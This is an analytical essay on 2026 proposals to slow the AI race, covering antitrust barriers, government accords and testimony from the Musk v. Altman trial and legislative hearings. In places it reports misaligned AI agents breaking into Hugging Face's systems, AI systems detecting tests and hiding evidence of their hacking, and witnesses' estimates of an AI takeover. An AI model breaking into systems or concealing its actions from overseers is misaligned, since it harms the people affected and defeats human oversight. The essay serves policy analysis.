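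Some colleagues at Anthropic wanted more than statements. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left on 8 September, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic were both racing and that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. Curi and colleagues report both posts. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree about whether it is right to keep working at a company that is trying its best in a race it can't stop.

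Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down in three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety work and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
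3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said pacing meant taking enough time to make each model safe and have outsiders confirm it, not halting training. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

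He also argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak then to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive and hack, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thus answers a question Achiam's objection left open, whether going slower would teach anyone anything. By his reasoning, pacing helps only if companies use the extra time for safety work, as Anthropic's staff transfers suggest it intends to do.

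Amodei's essay of 30 November turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News sets them out in some detail:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a model's risks when they begin training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before general release, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models. Authorities can block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
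- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
- **A waiting period.** Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
- **Standards that rise with capability.** Authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a given capability without matching safety and security.

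The waiting period is the most original of these. Amodei wants to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI designs and trains its successor without human involvement, the successor does the same, and so on. Even if AI could build each successor instantly, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six generations a year and give people at least two months to study each one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, which would allow up to 26 generations a year.

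The rule would need careful drafting. It limits the number of generations but not the size of each improvement. It also applies only when a model is much more capable than the last, so a company could avoid the wait by splitting a large advance into small ones. Anthropic's version exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and Tech Trenches complains that the company itself decides which work qualifies. The exemption is hard to drop, though, because one of the main purposes of the extra time is to produce a model that helps with alignment research.

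Altman and Brockman published their essay a few hours after Amodei's. They ask for limits on how far *superintelligence* may exceed human capabilities, and would raise those limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

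Altman and Brockman go further in one respect than Amodei, who hopes to make powerful AI safe by building it carefully. They think that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were too far beyond human understanding. So on Altman's view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify racing ahead. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces the post in which he admitted that this was "not a natural position" for him.

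They ask for less in most other respects. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they give governments no specific role and don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Their plan depends on an agreement among the labs instead of the law Amodei proposes. A lab that distrusts its rivals would have little reason to rely on such an agreement.

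### Checking that a rival has slowed

Any joint slowdown needs some way to measure progress. Altman and Brockman propose using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, along with other tests. Amodei welcomed this as a step toward a common measure. According to Diario TI, Pachocki, who had presented the idea a week earlier, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computes its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

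Perplexity might therefore not reflect some of the progress that matters most. Suppose two labs agree to stop at a certain score, and one then uses its computing power to teach its model to reason for longer. The model could become much better at hacking or research while its perplexity barely changed. The labs would have to rely on the other tests to detect this, and they would have to agree on those as well.

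Evaluators working inside a company could see more than its scores. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. But Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are letting evaluators in without quite giving them the employee-like access they promised. Even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect and finds such access expensive and annoying.

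He has a similar worry about written risk assessments. He finds the existing ones from Anthropic and OpenAI useful, and he takes it as a good sign that they often embarrass the companies. But he can't see how a law could specify them in a way that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy that it treats as the real one. An unwilling company could write only the document the law requires.

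It is also much easier for an evaluator to confirm that a particular training run hasn't started than to confirm that a company has slowed down. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during its delay, and they may produce much of the progress that the large run would later turn into a product. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed limiting the computing power that labs spend on AI research, largely for this reason.

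### Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Even if the labs could check on one another, American law might still forbid them to agree on a pace, and only Congress can fully settle whether they may. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A joint pause could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually apply a *rule of reason*, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, condemning them without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could easily put it in that category.

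The size of the danger depends on the scheme's design. Felstead considers one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem.

| How the labs commit themselves | Legal risk | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because nobody can count on the others |
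| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor | Moderate, because one lab's failed test still stops another's product | Larger |
| The labs sign a formal agreement to pause | High | Largest, if they keep to it |

The commitments, notification, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a prosecutor would use to prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. An association of engineers once argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not customers. But many company lawyers would advise against signing even if they expected to win, because the company could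 face years of litigation and triple damages, and a promise of leniency from the federal government would not bind state attorneys general.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the fear can also deter labs from much milder cooperation, such as testing models together, sharing safety information or pooling resources. An earlier article in Lawfare proposes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state in guidance that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Such guidance would help with joint testing, though probably less with a formal pause.

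Congress could solve the larger problem by requiring developers to stop when their models pass specified thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. This is an argument for Amodei's legislation over Altman and Brockman's shared standards, which would come close to a formal agreement if labs bound themselves to stop at a threshold. Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from the Sherman Act, but Felstead warns against a general exemption. Companies could easily use meetings about slowing development to discuss prices as well.

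Fudenberg and Koh's model offers a partial way around the law. The firms in it hold back without signing an agreement, which looks more like the first row of the table than the third. OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity makes it a little easier for rivals to watch one another, though it doesn't commit any other lab to anything. But the model requires conditions that may not hold, so relying on it would be rash.

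### What governments have agreed to

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as open to later regulation but mainly concerned with measures such as internal and external safety audits. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

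The accord could make promises easier to check, since a company's outside auditor could notice if it broke one. But nobody can enforce it, and it doesn't commit the companies to any pace. Trump is also unlikely to ask for such a commitment. The Associated Press reported that he vowed on the day of the signing never to "stifle" AI, which he sees as essential to competing with other countries and as a driver of the stock market.

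Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the administration's reasoning earlier that month: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If China pulled ahead in AI, he added, nothing else would matter. Bessent treats China's choice as fixed, as Altman treated Google's in 2015. He may be right that China would ignore an American pause, but the United States might still keep its lead through a short one, since six weeks is only a fraction of the lead that Amodei describes.

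Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly when judged by whether China would push the frontier forward by itself after catching up. Chinese labs would also gain less from distilling American models once those models stopped improving. So if the United States slowed down, China might slow down somewhat too, even without an agreement. How much it would slow is uncertain, and the argument would not hold if China had a large programme that didn't depend on American models.

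The American and Chinese governments have made a modest start on talking about AI. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei applauds in a footnote. Axios and Reuters report that the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither the hotline nor the dialogue limits how fast either country develops AI, but the hotline could still prevent a disaster. If American AI agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's did into Hugging Face's, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

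Amodei would rather slow China than trust it. According to The Business Times, he and OpenAI both support three bills to tighten controls on chip technology, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. Slowing a rival improves a developer's odds of winning without requiring it to rush its own work, and a longer lead gives it more time to pause. But export controls do nothing about the race between American companies, and China could respond by spending more on its own chips.

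### Powers to halt development

In July, before most of these events, the heads of the three leading labs each described the body they would like to see in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their plans to existing institutions:

| Who proposed it | Model | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a model's release from the first day |
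| Hassabis | FINRA, the American brokerage industry's regulator | An industry-funded body would begin with voluntary reviews, which could become a condition for selling models |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A forum led by the United States would certify countries and companies, and could deny access to models and markets |

Only Altman's plan was designed from the start to reach foreign rivals, and it depends on those rivals wanting access to American models. A country that believed it could soon build its own would have less to lose by refusing. Amodei's agency would act faster, but only on companies within its jurisdiction.

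The power to block a model also requires a threshold. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that in October Politico obtained a draft bill in which Anthropic proposed blocking models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face break-in would have fallen far below this threshold, since Amodei says that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Officials would have to judge what a model could do before it did it, because the power would be useless against the swarm he fears if they waited for the damage.

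Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and AP reports that some Republicans have joined them in proposing to slow AI down. Some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch" to stop their systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. A campaign group called Irreplaceable, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, wants to halt all frontier development. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

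Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote in reply to Amodei, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a full stop would be infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he doesn't want to lose the benefits. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. His answer would show whether he and Casar disagree about China or about whether anyone can build such AI safely, which a treaty would not resolve.

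### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want everyone to slow down because they are leading. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that rules suited to labs that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let incumbents keep out new competitors. He adds that Amodei gives great attention to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would control it. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Anthropic to a drug company that helps design an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

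The charge seems partly fair when applied to the power to block releases. A large company can pay for tests and wait for the result, while a small one might run out of money. A cautious regulator might also never approve an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. Either outcome would benefit Anthropic commercially.

But other parts of Amodei's proposal don't fit the charge well. His rules would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, which most start-ups don't have. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes shielding companies that obey the rules from lawsuits. A company mainly interested in protecting itself would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The 60-to-90-day wait would also be the biggest setback for whichever lab gains most from using its own models in research,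 which may well be Anthropic.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, is suspicious for a different reason. He wrote in September that technology companies have often asked for one thing in public and paid lobbyists to get the opposite. If they are doing that now, the incumbents could gain some goodwill while nothing changes. His suspicion is easier to test than Le Pogam's, because outsiders can compare the essays with what the companies' lobbyists and trade associations ask for when Congress drafts a bill.

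A self-interested proposal may still be a good one. Whether 90 days is long enough to study a new model doesn't depend on who suggested it. Motive matters more for claims outsiders can't check, such as how much a lab lost by pausing or how soon AI might build its own successor.

### Slowing a rival by threat

States that can't agree to slow down might still deter each other from racing. In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to do this, which they called *mutual assured AI malfunction*. If one state seems close to a decisive lead, others can sabotage its project, starting with spying and covert interference and going as far as cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would launch its missiles if it expected to be destroyed in return.

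Deterrence doesn't require trust, so it is attractive if Bessent is right about China. It also applies to a government determined to win, which a voluntary pause can't restrain. But it depends on each state knowing roughly how far the other has got. Satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas a laboratory may make its decisive advance on computers it was already using. A state that misjudges its rival's progress could attack for no reason or wait too long to act.

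The threat also begins to work only when someone seems close to dominating the rest. Before then, two states could race and train badly aligned systems without giving each other a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues count war with China among the three dangers of racing, and deterrence accepts some risk of that war to reduce the danger of losing the race. A government that chose deterrence would therefore have good reason to keep a hotline open with its rival.

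## What testimony can and cannot establish

Most of what outsiders know about these arguments comes from people who took part in them. Some testified in Oakland, others spoke to legislators, and several wrote emails or diary entries that they never expected a jury to read. They had different reasons to speak and faced different amounts of questioning, so some deserve more trust than others.

### Witnesses and documents at the trial

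A court witness risks prosecution for lying and must answer questions from a lawyer who wants to prove them wrong. In *Musk v. Altman*, these pressures sometimes worked well. Musk had claimed in a 2023 tweet that he gave OpenAI $100 million, but under questioning he put the figure at $38 million and said "I was mistaken", KTVU reported.

The lawyers also decide whom the jury hears. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) limited each side to the witnesses on a list it had submitted beforehand, unless the judge found good reason to allow another. Musk's side called Rosie Campbell, who described how OpenAI closed its long-term safety teams. OpenAI called Jeremy Kolter, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board. He testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, and that in his experience the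 company had not put profit first. Both may be right, since a company can close two teams and still employ many people on other safety work. But a juror who heard only one of them would have had a very different picture of OpenAI from a juror who heard both.

Judges also keep out *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it claims. In the same court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. She doesn't name him, but the date and description fit Jan Leike's complaint about safety and "shiny products". She let Helen Toner answer questions about an article she had co-written for The Economist, because Toner could explain her own words. Readers outside the courtroom aren't bound by this rule and can give Leike's posts some weight, but no lawyer has asked him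 what he meant.

Old emails are useful because their writers didn't know how things would turn out. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether he had proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, he replied, "I'm not sure what you mean by attach," but the email he forwarded in 2018 had used that word. People also write emails to get something, though. Musk predicted "certain failure" while arguing for a big expansion at OpenAI, Tesla or both, and when Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on its way to solving safety, he was writing to its main funder. The public has seen only the emails that one side or the other chose to use or publish.

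Brockman's private journal is better evidence of motive, because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone. In August 2017 he wrote that getting away from Musk might make him a billion dollars. About a month later he and Sutskever warned Musk about an "AGI dictatorship". That November he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him", meaning Musk, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). The entries show that Brockman was thinking about money around the time he warned Musk, but they can't show whether money or fear of a dictatorship mattered more to him, and he may not have known himself.

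### What Achiam's account supports

Achiam had money at stake too. He told Musk's lawyer that his share of OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, and Lopatto and Field reported that he had already sold shares for more than $10 million. He was also still an employee when he testified. He announced two months later, in July, that he was leaving, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026). Musk was asking the court to undo the for-profit company that made those shares valuable, so Achiam had good reason to want the jury to dislike Musk.

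His story wasn't entirely convenient for OpenAI, though. By 2026 the company was itself in a race towards AGI, and a witness who only wanted to please it could have described the insult without calling such a race reckless. The trophy also supports his account. The colleagues who gave it to Achiam praised him in the inscription for being a jackass "for safety", so they understood the quarrel to have been about safety and not, say, about Musk hiring away their friends.

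Musk's lawyer asked Achiam whether he had also had tense exchanges with Brockman, and whether good managers can push people hard enough to make them angry. Achiam agreed that they can. In KTVU's account of the questioning, the lawyer did not dispute that Musk had wanted to race. Lawyers often leave a damaging claim alone so that the jury won't hear it twice, so the lawyer's silence isn't an admission.

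Brockman had described the same meeting to the jury eight days earlier. In his account, Musk told the staff that OpenAI had no hope, that he would pursue AGI at Tesla, and that the most important thing was catching up. Brockman recalled that Musk also said he would not work on safety and gave this reason: "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose."

Khaleej Times summarised this as a plan to develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety. The remark, if Musk made it, is a little more thoughtful than that. It means that a developer's caution does no good if a careless rival is going to win. In the race condition, a low r_own is worth very little when the developer's chance of winning is close to zero. But Musk would have needed a further argument to justify neglecting safety at Tesla, because a careful developer that wins by becoming careless hasn't improved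 anything.

Brockman, a defendant with a stake he valued at $30 billion, had more to gain than Achiam. Achiam could also have read about Brockman's testimony before giving his own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Musk's emails are stronger evidence because he wrote them himself, years before the lawsuit. They confirm that he thought OpenAI was losing to Google and that he saw Tesla as the only path with any hope, but the only evidence that he meant to give up on safety is Brockman's testimony.

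We can be fairly confident that Musk wanted to catch up with Google quickly, and that some of OpenAI's staff told him this was reckless. It is less clear how many staff thought so. Achiam said that "a few of us" in a room of 50 or 60 people shared his concern, and no one has reported how many agreed with Musk or had no opinion.

Neither Achiam's memory nor the trophy shows whether he was right. Later events don't either. By Musk's own testimony, Tesla wasn't making AGI in 2026, so the race Achiam objected to never got far enough to show how dangerous it would have been.

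### What the court left undecided

The judge did not want the jury to consider whether building AGI was dangerous. Before the jurors came in, she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," ABC News reported. When Musk's lawyer asked him what was the worst AI could do, Musk answered that it could kill everyone. The judge told him not to make such statements again.

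She had drawn a finer line before the trial, when OpenAI tried to exclude Stuart Russell. He had offered four opinions, and she ruled on them separately:

| Russell's opinion | Ruling |
|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Allowed |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it carries substantial risks | Allowed |
| Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks | Allowed |
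| If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic | Excluded |

Russell had supported the last opinion with other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction, which he did not adopt as his own. The judge wrote that an expert can't simply pass on such claims, and that they might unfairly prejudice the jury. This was reasonable in a case about a charity. But it meant the jury could hear why companies race and not how much harm a race might do, and anyone trying to apply the race condition needs to know both.

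The jurors decided even less than they might have, because all nine agreed on 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The claim against Microsoft was also dismissed, Fortune (2026) reported.

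The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026). The form instructed them to stop there if they found the claims late, so they never said whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's mission, let alone whether Musk's plan had been reckless. They had to decide only whether any harm to Musk came before August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, the dates that IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives for the three claims. Neither OpenAI nor Musk can fairly cite the verdict to support its view of how AGI should be built.

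Musk promised to appeal, but a losing party normally has to wait until the whole case is over. The judge had split the case in two and left his antitrust claims for later. On 19 May he asked her to enter a final judgment on the first part so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary that follows the case into August 2026, reports that she had not done so and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. Headlines about an appeal that summer may have misled readers, because xAI had appealed in a different case, about trade secrets.

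If Musk appeals and wins, a court might eventually rule on whether OpenAI broke its promises, but it wouldn't have to address racing. The remaining claims are about whether OpenAI and Microsoft have competed unfairly. A mediator has been trying to settle the entire dispute since July.

### What former employees told legislators

Legislators can ask the questions that the judge ruled out. Their witnesses usually read a prepared statement and recommend a policy, and they can quote anyone. Legislators question them, but less rigorously than a hostile lawyer who has spent months reading their private emails. Legislative testimony is therefore a good way to learn what informed people believe and want, but a weaker test of whether they are right.

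William Saunders worked on OpenAI's technical staff for three years and spoke to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and that its Superalignment team had struggled to get the resources it needed. He thought AGI might be only three years away. He blamed incentives that apply to the whole industry, which is closer to blaming competition than most of the trial testimony about OpenAI.

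Saunders's most useful claim was about security. He said there had been long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. He was in a position to know this, and an auditor with OpenAI's old records could check it. The claim also counts against the argument for racing, though he didn't mention this. If hundreds of people could have stolen the leading model, any one of them could have ended the advantage OpenAI gained by being first.

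Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast the future of AI for OpenAI, told another Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing each other towards superintelligence" and plan to get there by automating AI research (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He feared that developers would by then have trouble noticing misalignment at all, because AI systems increasingly detect when someone is testing them, researchers are losing the ability to follow the systems' reasoning, and the systems are becoming good enough at hacking to hide evidence of what they have done.

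Some of this was second-hand. Kokotajlo left OpenAI before the events of 2026, and he supported his warning by quoting Dan Selsam, a researcher still at the company, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Gonzalez Rogers would probably have called the quotation hearsay, but it is better evidence about daily work at OpenAI than anything Kokotajlo could have said himself.

Kokotajlo also cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to, for example, 10%. The companies could use the rest to serve customers, lower prices and study safety. He said that if they were really slowing down, their progress towards automated research would visibly bend downwards.

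A cut from 50% to 10% would leave each company with a fifth of its present computing power for research, but it would limit research's share of computing power rather than the total amount. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, the amount for research would return to its present level in a little over two years, though it would still be a fifth of what it would have been without the cut. The company would also have to separate safety research from other research, and much work on making AI more reliable counts as both. Gan's model of three racing labs doesn't independently support Kokotajlo's fears, because its 75% chance of catastrophe came from the group he leads.

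### The New York hearing

Five days later Kokotajlo testified again, under subpoena, to all 51 members of the New York City Council. He repeated his warning that the industry may think it has solved a problem when it has only applied "duct tape that will fall off later". The subpoena compelled him to attend, but his statement was still the same kind of evidence as his Senate testimony, since he told both bodies much the same thing.

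Jacob Coxon came voluntarily. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and had left Anthropic only a month before, so he could compare the two from recent, inside knowledge. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports his warning that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff check it less carefully than they used to. He had spent the end of his time at Anthropic trying to automate his own job, and when he resigned he said that neither company was acting responsibly. If he is right, the two differ too little in safety to justify either racing the other.

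The council also subpoenaed Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. Turner said he had sent Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who "never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime. This is only Turner's side, but it is more specific than anything OpenAI's founders wrote about DeepMind. Turner describes a busy executive who delegated a warning and whose company went ahead before it was dealt with, which doesn't much resemble the "AGI dictatorship" the founders feared.

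Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". These figures describe the total risk on the present path, not the part that haste adds, so they can't be used directly in the race condition. If haste adds 5 points of a 50% risk, slowing down would achieve little by itself, but if it adds 30, slowing down could remove more than half of the risk.

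According to Gioino's summary, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk is. They may have been uncertain, or their lawyers may have advised them not to give a number. Either way, a company that justifies its speed by pointing to a worse rival is comparing the size of two risks. If it has no estimate of either, it is asking the public to trust its intuition.

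### What witnesses say about each premise

The argument for racing has five premises, and the witnesses were much more help with some than with others.

| Premise | What witnesses said | How directly | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody will build AGI anyway | Saunders thought it plausible within three years; Kokotajlo expects automated AI research soon | Forecasts of when, with little on whether one lab's restraint would matter | What rivals did while OpenAI and Anthropic paused |
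| The first to build it gains a large, lasting advantage | Russell expected a very big one; Saunders said that many engineers could have stolen the best models | Expert opinion from Russell; first-hand but old knowledge from Saunders | How quickly followers catch up, and outside tests of security |
| The rival would handle AGI worse | Musk criticised Page; Altman and Brockman criticised Musk; Turner criticised Google | First-hand, but often from competitors and about character | The same safety tests for every developer, and a record of who can overrule its leaders |
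| Going faster raises the chance of being first | Brockman said Musk thought only Tesla could catch Google | Shows what Musk believed, and he was wrong about OpenAI | Leads measured over several years, and how rivals respond |
| Haste adds less danger than it removes | Achiam called racing reckless; Coxon said people no longer check code carefully; Kolter had not seen OpenAI put profit before safety | First-hand about working habits, opinion about the danger | Internal schedules that show which tests a rival's progress cut short, and an estimate of the resulting risk |

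The last premise compares two dangers, but nobody in the table testified about both. Achiam and Coxon spoke about the danger of going fast, and Musk spoke about the danger of letting Google win. Even if all three were truthful, their testimony would not establish which danger is greater.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Nearly all the witnesses before legislators had left their companies, often because they disapproved of them. Employees who are content with the pace have little reason to resign or testify, so the testimony can't establish how common the witnesses' views are.

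Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 think it is moving recklessly. If one in 20 of these critics testifies, and only one of the other 900 employees does, legislators will hear from five critics and one supporter. They might conclude that most of the staff are alarmed when nine in ten are not. If 500 employees were critics and people testified at the same rates, legislators would hear from 25 critics and perhaps one supporter. There would be many more witnesses, but the hearing would be lopsided in both cases.

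Other pressures keep critics quiet. Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter from current and former AI employees who wrote that broad confidentiality agreements blocked them from voicing their concerns, and that some feared retaliation. Shares can have the same effect. An employee with $50 million in a company that is about to go public has a strong reason to keep any doubts private, at least until they can sell. So legislators may hear disproportionately from critics rather than contented staff, and still miss most of the critics.

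The July staff letter avoids some of these problems, because more than 1,100 people signed it while still employed at leading AI companies. But the signers asked only for the ability to slow down, and nobody knows how many colleagues read the letter and declined to sign. An anonymous survey of everyone at each lab would be more informative, especially if it included a question about whether a rival's progress had ever shortened a safety test they worked on. Those who answered yes could name the test, and an outside investigator could check the dates.
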